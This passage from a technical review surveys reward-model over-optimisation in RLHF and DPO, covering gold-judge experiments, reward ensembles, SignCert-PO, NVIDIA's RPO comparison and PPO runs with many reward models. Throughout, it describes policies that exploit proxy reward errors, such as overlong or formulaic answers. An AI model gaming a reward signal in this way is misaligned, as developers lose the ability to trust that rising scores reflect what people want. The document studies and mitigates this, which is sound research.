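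For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies that were allowed to move far from the starting model often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter policy over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion one was less prone to over-optimisation, especially with IPO. This differs from Gao and colleagues' result for policy size, perhaps because a DPO policy also acts as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

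Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well, so the data can't settle which formula is right, and the curve's broad shape is much better supported than its exact form.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that very different policies can minimise the DPO loss. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest when the policy treats A and B equally. The policy can do this by splitting all the probability between them, or by giving almost all of it to C, which never appears in the data. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, which leaves many unseen responses that probability can shift to.

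A stronger labeller would correct mislabelled pairs but would not add missing ones. Fresh samples from the policy should help more with the missing pairs, which fits the gains from online DPO described earlier. Rafailov and colleagues studied only fixed datasets, so their curves may overstate over-optimisation for methods that keep sampling.

Each DPO policy implies a reward that can be used to rank the preference pairs. Among policies of the same size, the accuracy of this ranking had no discernible relationship with the win rate, so a developer can't rely on it to decide when to stop training.

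### Ensembles of reward models

If different proxies make different mistakes, combining several should make the mistakes harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and

mean − λ · variance,

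where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose five proxy reward models score one response 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 3.6. The means are 1.0 and 1.2, so averaging selects the second response because of one extreme score. Comparing the lowest scores, 0.9 and 0.5, selects the first. So does subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, which gives about 1.0 and 0.5 when λ = 0.5.

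Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree. In best-of-N sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation up to N = 12,500, but the mean showed some when the labels were noisy.

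Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance a lot. An ensemble of four or five proxies was enough. Ensembles still helped when the individual proxies were larger, so an ensemble can add to the benefit of a stronger reward model.

Running five reward models takes more compute than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less compute because its three output layers share one network. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, this ensemble reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models.

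The main objection is that members of an ensemble often share the same errors. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. At the largest size, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different responses highest out of 16 more than half the time, so almost identical test accuracy evidently does not make reward models interchangeable in training.

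Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members shared one, and both beat single reward models. Coste and colleagues used the weaker kind, in which members share a pretrained model. Members that share a single network are presumably even more likely to make the same errors.

Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member had the same bias. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answers. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theory, an ensemble approaches the gold result as it grows if its errors average out to zero, but adding members can't remove an error they all share. Ensembles therefore reduce a reward model's random errors, while consistent biases, such as favouring longer answers, need better data or a different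 kind of judge.

### Advantage sign robustness

A newer paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), uses a single reward model and limits the influence of its least reliable scores. Its method builds on Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so if the reward model gets the sign wrong, it pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

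The method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's output layer would have to change to flip each sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the vector of features that the reward model computes for the response, and h̄ is the group's average vector. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of change to guard against.

For example, two responses may both have an advantage of 0.5, while their features lie 2 and 10 units from the average. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first response keeps 60% of its advantage, and the second's advantage is multiplied by −1, which reverses its update. The second response is unusual for its group, so a small error in the output layer could account for its whole advantage.

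Ono and colleagues tested the method with the gold-model design. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold judge preferred to a human-written reference. UWO is Coste and colleagues' variance penalty, used here with three smaller reward models. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO estimates the reward model's uncertainty from the data it was trained on.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
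|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO did best in three of these four settings, with almost no extra running time. The gain was very large for the small Pythia policy, whose proxy was also small, and negligible for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy on summaries. The gain was also largest when the proxy was trained on little preference data. Better optimisation can evidently make up for part of a reward model's weakness, and matters less as the reward model improves. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, training with ordinary Dr.GRPO made the policy worse.

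As the Pythia policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on new responses dropped towards 50% under Dr.GRPO, but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. A reward model's strength can therefore change during a run as the policy changes. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and with a very small one its gold reward collapsed too. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the gold judge's win rate. A developer without a gold judge could not do that, so results in practice may be worse.

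### The gold judge is also a model

Gao and colleagues' main reservation about their design is that the gold reward may not match what people want. The experiment measures the proxy models' errors relative to the gold model, so it misses any errors the gold model makes about human preferences. The riddle is one example. Given 30,000 responses to choose from, the proxy picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave "A sponge".

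Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that any reward model compresses many human values into a simpler signal, and that optimisation exploits what this signal leaves out. Their argument applies to a gold model as much as to a proxy.

Proxies also learn directly from the gold model's labels, and in Gao and colleagues' experiment the proxy and gold models were both GPT-3 models. As with GPT-4 in the SimPO experiments, a bias that judge and proxy share can be mistaken for quality, so the gold score may rise where a person would see over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same worry about using their largest T5 reward model to judge policies trained against smaller ones, because all of these reward models had learnt from the same data. They therefore added PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preference data, as a second judge.

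The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Each curve is least reliable at its right-hand end, where responses are far from the starting policy and may be as out of distribution for the gold model as for the proxy. Some of the measured decline could therefore be the gold model's own error.

These problems affect the numbers more than the general finding. Over-optimisation also appeared in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 judged policies trained on human preferences. But the values of a and b, like NVIDIA's later test of a strong judge against a learnt copy, describe how well one model imitates another. A developer can't use them to work out the KL divergence at which human readers would start to prefer an earlier checkpoint.

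## NVIDIA's test of a strong judge against a learnt copy

The gold-model experiments trained policies against proxies and used the gold judge only to measure the results. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained policies directly against the judge, so they could compare a reward model that was perfect by definition with a copy learnt from its labels. Online training beat offline training when the judge supplied the rewards, but did much worse than offline training when the copy supplied them.

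### The judge and the three kinds of training

The judge is Nemotron-4-340B-RM, NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model. According to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), a linear layer predicts the five HelpSteer ratings, and a weighted sum turns them into one reward. NVIDIA trained the model on only about 10,000 human-annotated examples. The experiment defines a better response as one that the judge scores higher, so it doesn't matter here whether people agree with the judge.

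The policies are Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues first trained them to imitate 100,000 responses from another NVIDIA model. Each starting policy then wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The judge scored the responses, and the highest-scoring one for each prompt became the preferred response in a pair with a randomly chosen one.

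Offline training (called single-pass on-policy training earlier) uses these pairs as they are. In online training, the policy generates four new responses per prompt at every step, and either the judge or a reward model learnt from the preference data scores them. The offline policy and the online policy trained against the learnt reward model therefore draw on the same judgements.

Sun and colleagues evaluated each trained policy by having the judge compare its responses with the starting policy's on 1,024 held-out prompts. They preferred this to the usual benchmarks because MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much during training to show a clear trend.

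### Matching reward differences

Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which NVIDIA first used in training the Nemotron-4 models, resembles DPO but takes account of how much better the preferred response is. As in DPO, the policy implies a reward for each response,

ρ(y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

DPO pushes the implied rewards of the two responses ever further apart. RPO tries to make their difference match the reward model's. In the version called rpo-bwd, both differences become probabilities:

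target = σ( η · ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ) ), policy = σ( ρ(a) − ρ(b) ),

where η sets the scale of the reward model's scores. The loss is the KL divergence between the two, and the push on the pair is proportional to target minus policy.

If the judge scores two responses 5.6 and 5.4 and η is 10, the target is σ(10 × 0.2) = σ(2), or 88%. The policy's figure starts at 50%, so training makes the better response more likely. This effect weakens as the figure approaches 88% and reverses if it overshoots. DPO is the special case in which the reward difference is infinite, so the target is always 100%. With four responses, the method replaces σ with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one.

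Unlike in DPO, the size of the reward model's scores therefore matters as well as their order.

### Win rates and rewards

The table shows results on the held-out prompts. The 8B figures are averages over three runs with 95% confidence intervals, while each 70B figure comes from a single run. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

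| Training | 8B win rate (%) | 8B average reward | 70B win rate (%) | 70B average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50 | 5.284 | 50 | 5.469 |
| Offline DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 81.7 | 5.805 |
| Offline rpo-bwd, four responses | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 5.525 ± 0.007 | 77.1 | 5.788 |
| Online rpo-bwd, true judge | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 5.66 ± 0.03 | 85.7 | 5.916 |
| Online RLOO, true judge | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 5.617 ± 0.008 | 78.5 | 5.796 |
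| Online rpo-bwd, learnt model | 57.3 ± 1.6 | 5.355 ± 0.014 | 52.9 | 5.503 |
| Online RLOO, learnt model | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 5.335 ± 0.002 | 52.6 | 5.484 |

Replacing the judge with the learnt model lowered online rpo-bwd's score by 21 points at 8B and 33 points at 70B. Whether the online method beats offline training therefore depends on the reward model. With the learnt model, online training raised average reward about a third as much as offline DPO did at 8B, and about a tenth as much at 70B. The pattern held on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, which come from outside the training collection. There the 70B policies scored 82.2% with offline DPO, 85.5% with online training using the judge, and 52.2% with online training using the learnt model.

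Sun and colleagues also show that during training against the learnt model, its reward keeps rising while the judge's falls, which is the over-optimisation described in the previous section. The table's results come from before the worst of that decline, because the team regularly saved checkpoints and kept the one the judge scored highest on a separate set of prompts. A developer with only the learnt model could not choose a checkpoint this way, so 57.3% and 52.9% are probably optimistic.

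### How secure the reversal is

Each 70B result comes from a single run, which leaves one half of the reversal, online rpo-bwd's 4-point lead over offline DPO, less certain than the other. With 1,024 prompts, that lead has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of prompts, treating the two scores as independent. Training runs also vary, so the lead could shrink in a repeat. The 29-point gap between DPO and the learnt model is far too large for either kind of chance to explain, and the learnt model's 52.9% is barely distinguishable from no improvement.

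Online rpo-bwd and offline DPO also differ in their loss and number of responses. Offline rpo-bwd matches the online run on both, so comparing the two rpo-bwd runs gives better evidence for the value of fresh responses. The judge-trained policy leads offline rpo-bwd by 8.4 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B. The 70B policy gained its lead with an online run that covered at most 16,000 prompts, 13% of the set, while offline training used all 120,000.

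Online training did not always win, even with a perfect reward model. At 70B, RLOO trained against the judge scored 78.5%, below offline DPO's 81.7%, and several of its runs crashed. The choice of algorithm can evidently cancel the advantage of a better reward signal. With the learnt model, rpo-bwd and RLOO ended within a point of each other at both sizes, so the problem there is probably the reward model rather than the objective.

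A more serious problem is that the same judge both trains and evaluates the winning policy. If the judge rewards a pointless habit, such as a formulaic opening, online training can find and amplify it, and the evaluation will count this as improvement. The offline policy also learns from the judge's labels, but only on responses that the starting policy happened to write, so it has less opportunity to exploit such habits. Some of the lead of about 8 points could therefore disappear if humans judged the responses. Even so, the learnt model failed at its task, which was to stand in for this particular judge.

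Wang, Bukharin and colleagues avoided this circularity in the HelpSteer2-Preference project by using GPT-4 Turbo as a separate judge. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct either offline, with DPO on their human preference data, or online, with PPO or REINFORCE against their best reward model, which scored 94.1% on RewardBench. Their version of REINFORCE used the same leave-one-out comparison as RLOO.

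| Training | AlpacaEval 2 LC (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Average response length on MT-Bench (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Offline DPO, three variants | 40.4–41.1 | 52.6–52.9 | 1,497–1,515 |
| PPO | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

Online training again did better, this time with a reward model learnt from human annotations, so a learnt reward model can be good enough. How much online training helped depended heavily on the algorithm. PPO and REINFORCE used the same reward model but ended 26 points apart on Arena-Hard. Longer answers may account for some of that gap, but the length-controlled scores also differ by almost 14 points.

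### What was wrong with the learnt model

According to the appendix to Sun and colleagues' paper, each learnt reward model started from the same checkpoint as its policy, so the 8B policy had an 8B reward model and the 70B policy had a 70B one. Both were trained for one pass over the preference data, the 8B model with the Bradley-Terry loss and the 70B model with regression. The paper doesn't report how often either model agreed with the judge, so we can't tell what level of accuracy was too low.

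The reward model's size alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The 70B reward model produced a smaller gain than the 8B one, although it also had a stronger policy to improve. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), increasing a learnt labeller from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised its average agreement with human preferences only from 62.5% to 65.7%. The HelpSteer2 reward model also had 70 billion parameters, but it started from a finished chat model and followed the more elaborate two-stage training recipe described earlier. Sun and colleagues conclude that naive training on the preference data is probably not sufficient, and leave better recipes to later work.

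Two other experiments make their result look less general, because in both, online training with a reward model learnt from the same data beat offline training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter model as the gold judge, with policies and learnt preference models of 770 million parameters. Both kinds of training used the IPO loss. On four datasets, the online policies reached a higher peak win rate and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The learnt models also ranked responses more accurately than the offline policies did, though the learnt models became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data.

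Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found the same for summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their reward model and policy started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same preference data. The policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO then trained the policy on those pairs. This beat DPO on the original pairs by 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes.

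The result is puzzling because the reward model cannot contain information about preferences that the original pairs lack. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn the rule for judging from limited data, and online training can then find a policy that satisfies that rule. They tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. With two-word summaries, the gain from online training shrank to about one point. The gain disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, which nobody can judge without knowing that summary.

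Differences in the data may explain part of the conflict with NVIDIA's result. Swamy and colleagues' main dataset contained summaries from many different policies, while all of NVIDIA's pairs came from the starting policy. When Swamy and colleagues also used only the starting policy's responses, online DPO from that policy roughly matched offline DPO, although a round of online DPO on top of the offline policy still raised the win rate. A tie is still far from a loss of 13 points or more, so the data can't be the whole explanation. Another difference is that Swamy and colleagues' policy wrote its summaries in one batch, so it could not keep adapting to the reward model's errors. That can't be the whole explanation either, since Tang and colleagues sampled new responses at every step. Another possibility is that a 340-billion-parameter judge of general chat is harder to copy than a judge of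 summaries.

### When theory predicts a reversal

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares, in theory, DPO with learning a reward first and then optimising it, assuming unlimited data. It calls a reward model strong if it can represent the true reward exactly, and a policy strong if it can represent the ideal policy. With a strong reward model and a weak policy, learning a reward first is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better. With a weak reward model and a strong policy, DPO is at least as good, because it avoids the reward model's errors. If the reward model and the policy have matching limitations, the two methods perform equally well.

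When data is limited, a reward model has the advantage over DPO. In one of their constructed tasks, the reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the error of an idealised reward learner shrinks roughly as k · log d / n, and DPO's as d / n. With 1,000 features of which 20 matter, the reward learner's error is about a seventh of DPO's, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because each word's probability has to reflect everything that might follow it, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

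Shi and colleagues also produced the reversal on a small scale with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They froze half of the policy's layers to limit what it could learn. Online DPO then did worse than optimising the true reward but better than optimising a deliberately weakened reward model.

This theory can explain both halves of NVIDIA's result, but only after the fact. Because the learnt model and the policy shared an architecture and a checkpoint, the theory suggests that they would tie with unlimited data and that the reward model would do better with limited data. The large loss must come from something the theory leaves out, most likely the learnt model's errors on responses unlike those in its training data.

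### When to train online

Sun and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of online training, preferably with rpo-bwd, when a strong reward model or a program that can check answers is available. With plenty of human labelling instead, they recommend repeated offline training with new preferences for each round. They say offline methods can be competitive with only one fixed preference dataset, because online training would depend on a newly learnt reward model.

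NVIDIA followed the first recommendation in its next family of models. In *Llama-Nemotron*, Bercovich, Levy and colleagues (2025) trained a 49-billion-parameter model with two rounds of online RPO, using Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the reward model from the HelpSteer2-Preference project. The trained model's Arena-Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1, and its scores improved on every other benchmark they used except IFEval. The recipe therefore works well, but they did not train the same model offline, so the gain doesn't show that online training was necessary.

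The advice is hard to follow because a developer first has to know whether a reward model is strong, and benchmark accuracy can mislead. Nemotron-4-340B-RM had the highest RewardBench accuracy of any model when NVIDIA released it, but the policy trained on its labels came last of the nine in Frick and colleagues' human vote.

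## PPO with seventeen reward models

NVIDIA's policies lost most of their gain when a learnt copy replaced the judge. Experiments that ran PPO with a wider range of learnt reward models suggest that a very poor reward model ruins the policy, but that once the reward model is moderately good, a higher benchmark score adds little to the policy's average performance.

### A 70-billion-parameter reward model for a 13-billion-parameter policy

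In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model trained to imitate good answers. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs or on a mix of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. They used each reward model for a PPO run on the UltraFeedback prompts and, separately, to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model. All scores are percentages. The best-of-16 column averages fewer benchmarks than the last column, so the two are not directly comparable.

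| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | PPO: grade-school maths | PPO: AlpacaEval 2 LC | PPO: average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 46.0 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

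Training the 13B reward model on the mix raised its RewardBench score by 18.8 points, but the policy trained with it averaged 0.6 points lower. With UltraFeedback data, increasing the reward model from 13B to 70B parameters added 12.6 points on RewardBench and 4.2 points in best-of-16 sampling, but only 0.6 points after PPO. The next table breaks down the PPO gain by task.

| Task | Starting policy | PPO, 13B reward model | PPO, 70B reward model |
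|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 54.4 | 55.8 |

The larger reward model helped most with reasoning, raising the grade-school maths score by five points. It was also better at picking working code in best-of-16 sampling, where it raised the score on one coding test from 29.3% to 37.2%. The coding scores after PPO showed none of that advantage, but a problem counts as solved in those scores if any of ten attempts succeeds, which makes them less sensitive to a better first answer.

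A larger reward model also made it safer to lower the KL penalty, though these averages mostly don't show it. When Ivison and colleagues lowered the penalty, the policy trained with the 13B reward model got much worse overall, but the one trained with the 70B reward model did not. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxy reward models are less prone to over-optimisation. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose as the penalty fell, while maths scores dropped. They also kept rising over three passes through the prompts, although instruction following peaked after half a pass and maths after one. Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval 2, which is linked to GPT-4 as the reward models are, would have trained for too long.

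### Four responses and six domains

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than its predecessor and to track results in actual use. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. A reward model that prefers the correct response to a single incorrect one 85% of the time would prefer it to all three only 61% of the time (0.85³), if the comparisons were independent. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased queries from real users, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them.

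The Factuality domain tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors, and Maths tests whether it can identify a correct solution. In Precise Instruction Following, only one response satisfies a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. Safety covers when to refuse a request, and Focus includes polished responses that go off topic. Ties has prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one and give the correct answers similar scores. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

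### Where the results level off

Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT using PPO, with each of 17 reward models in separate runs. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1% on nine benchmarks. A version trained with DPO, on the same Tülu preference data as most of the reward models, averaged 60.3%. Each PPO figure below is for the best checkpoint from several training settings. "Both" means the Tülu preferences plus Skywork's, and the best-of-16 column again uses a different set of benchmarks.

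| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 83.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 85.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B RL | Both | 64.9 | 81.6 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 78.8 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 78.5 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.9 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
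| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 58.9 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.5 | 76.2 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, deliberately poor | 41.4 | 67.9 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, deliberately poor | 22.1 | 54.2 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, deliberately poor | 6.1 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 88.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
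| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 88.6 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.5 | 89.3 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 88.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 87.1 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The first nine reward models score between 49.8% and 68.5% on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them all finish between 59.5% and 60.7%, about the same as the DPO version. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest RewardBench 2 score of the nine.

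Malik and colleagues deliberately made the poor reward models by flipping preferences in the training data. The one that scored 22.1%, close to guessing, left the policy's average almost unchanged. The one that scored 6.1% nearly always prefers a wrong response, and it lowered the average by 16 points. This matches the earlier algebra of wrong labels, in which the signal vanishes at chance level and reverses below it. The results level off somewhere between benchmark scores of 41.4% and 49.8%, though each of those bounds rests on a single reward model.

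### Reward models from another lineage

The last five reward models have the five highest RewardBench scores in the table, yet PPO produced a worse policy with each of them than with any of the first nine. Across all 17 models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results, calculated from the table, is about 0.7. Without the three deliberately poor reward models, it is about −0.7.

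Three of the five start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is closely related to the policy. It shares a base model and tokenizer with the Tülu 3 models and differs from them only in later training. Even so, the choice of starting model had a large effect. With both preference datasets and the same training settings, PPO reached 60.4% with the reward model built from Tülu, and 54.5% and 55.8% with the two built from Llama Instruct. With Tülu preferences alone, the figures were 59.5% and 60.3% for Tülu and 56.4% for Llama Instruct. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reran PPO with the Llama-based reward models and a lower KL penalty.

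The other two start from the right model but were trained only on Skywork's preferences, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO run. At matched settings, this lowered the score by one or two points, less than changing the starting model did.

Malik and colleagues did not establish why lineage matters. They did find that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from the model they were trained from, so a Llama-based reward model may push a Tülu policy towards a style that doesn't suit it. The value function may also contribute. In Ivison and colleagues' version of PPO, it starts as a copy of the reward model. If Malik and colleagues' code did the same, a mismatched reward model would have harmed training through both the rewards and the value function.

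DPO needs no value function, so a difference in lineage between the reward model and the policy may hurt it less. In Frick and colleagues' human vote, a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family produced the third-best of nine Llama policies. Lineage could still have contributed to the gap between PairRM and ArmoRM in the SimPO experiments, because ArmoRM, unlike PairRM, came from the same family as the Llama-3 policy.

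### Choosing a response and training a policy

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model selects responses much better than how well it works in PPO training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT, and the correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. Using Tülu 3 8B SFT also helped, because stronger policies got so many of their 16 responses right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

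In best-of-N sampling, a reward model's mistake affects only one answer, and choosing the best of 16 responses shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of only about 1.8. PPO trains the policy on the reward model's mistakes, so they can affect later responses, and it moves the policy's responses further from those the benchmark tested. PPO also uses the size of the gaps between scores, which a ranking test doesn't measure.

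Some mistakes even have opposite effects in the two settings. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy with a single prompt. In the simplest case, training pushes a response up in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response (reward 0.5) 50% of the time, a bad one (reward 0) 49% of the time, and an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. The push toward a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average. This is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for the excellent one, so the push toward the mediocre response is about 16 times as strong. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time.

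A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a 0 would remove this attraction and could speed up learning. In best-of-16 sampling, the same mistake would only do harm, because the excellent response appears in about 15% of batches, and in the others the mediocre response would no longer score higher than a bad one.

Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, regardless of what the policy tends to write. Shang and colleagues tried versions that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted the result of RLHF better, though the correlation could still be weak.

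### Evidence from weaker reward models

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined some poor reward models, whereas most of those discussed so far were at least decent. They first cleaned HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They had GPT-4 judge every pair four times and discarded pairs with an empty response, two identical responses, a toxic preferred response or an even split of verdicts. GPT-4 disagreed with the original label on 29% of the training pairs they kept.

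They then used the cleaned test sets to evaluate four existing reward models of about 7 billion parameters, and trained Alpaca-7B against each with PPO. Human judges compared the trained policy's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned test set | RewardBench | Policy wins | Ties | Policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
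| Beaver-7B | 46.3 | 59.2 | 51 | 24 | 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2 | 66.0 | 58 | 20 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0 | 64.0 | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2 | 74.7 | 80 | 18 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a better reward model gives a better policy. The results at the ends of the table support this, but those in the middle fit less well. Ziya and Pythia differ by less than two points in accuracy, but their policies' win rates differ by 22 points. From Pythia to Starling, the win rate stays at 80% and only the loss rate falls. The table also lacks a result for Alpaca-7B before PPO, so it doesn't show whether Beaver improved the policy.

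The PPO runs used the cleaned data only for testing. Liu and colleagues used only DPO to compare training on the cleaned data with training on the original data. Cleaning improved both policies they tried, according to a 34-billion-parameter reward model. This is modest evidence that cleaner labels help, since both the cleaning and the scoring relied on models.

### Newer tests of benchmarks against PPO

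Two tests from 2026 confirm that benchmark scores do not reliably predict the quality of the trained policy, but the choice of reward model mattered a great deal in both. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. They scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, with 87.9% and 88.5% respectively on RewardBench 2. When each was used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy, the policy improved steadily with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B, even though the reward rose throughout both runs.

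Lai and colleagues suspect that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it used bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reward models' written reasons with reference explanations. On a benchmark of human preferences, the reasons failed this check for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Comparing two reward models can't establish the cause, but Lai and colleagues also found that training a reward model to give sound reasons led to better policies than training it on verdicts alone.

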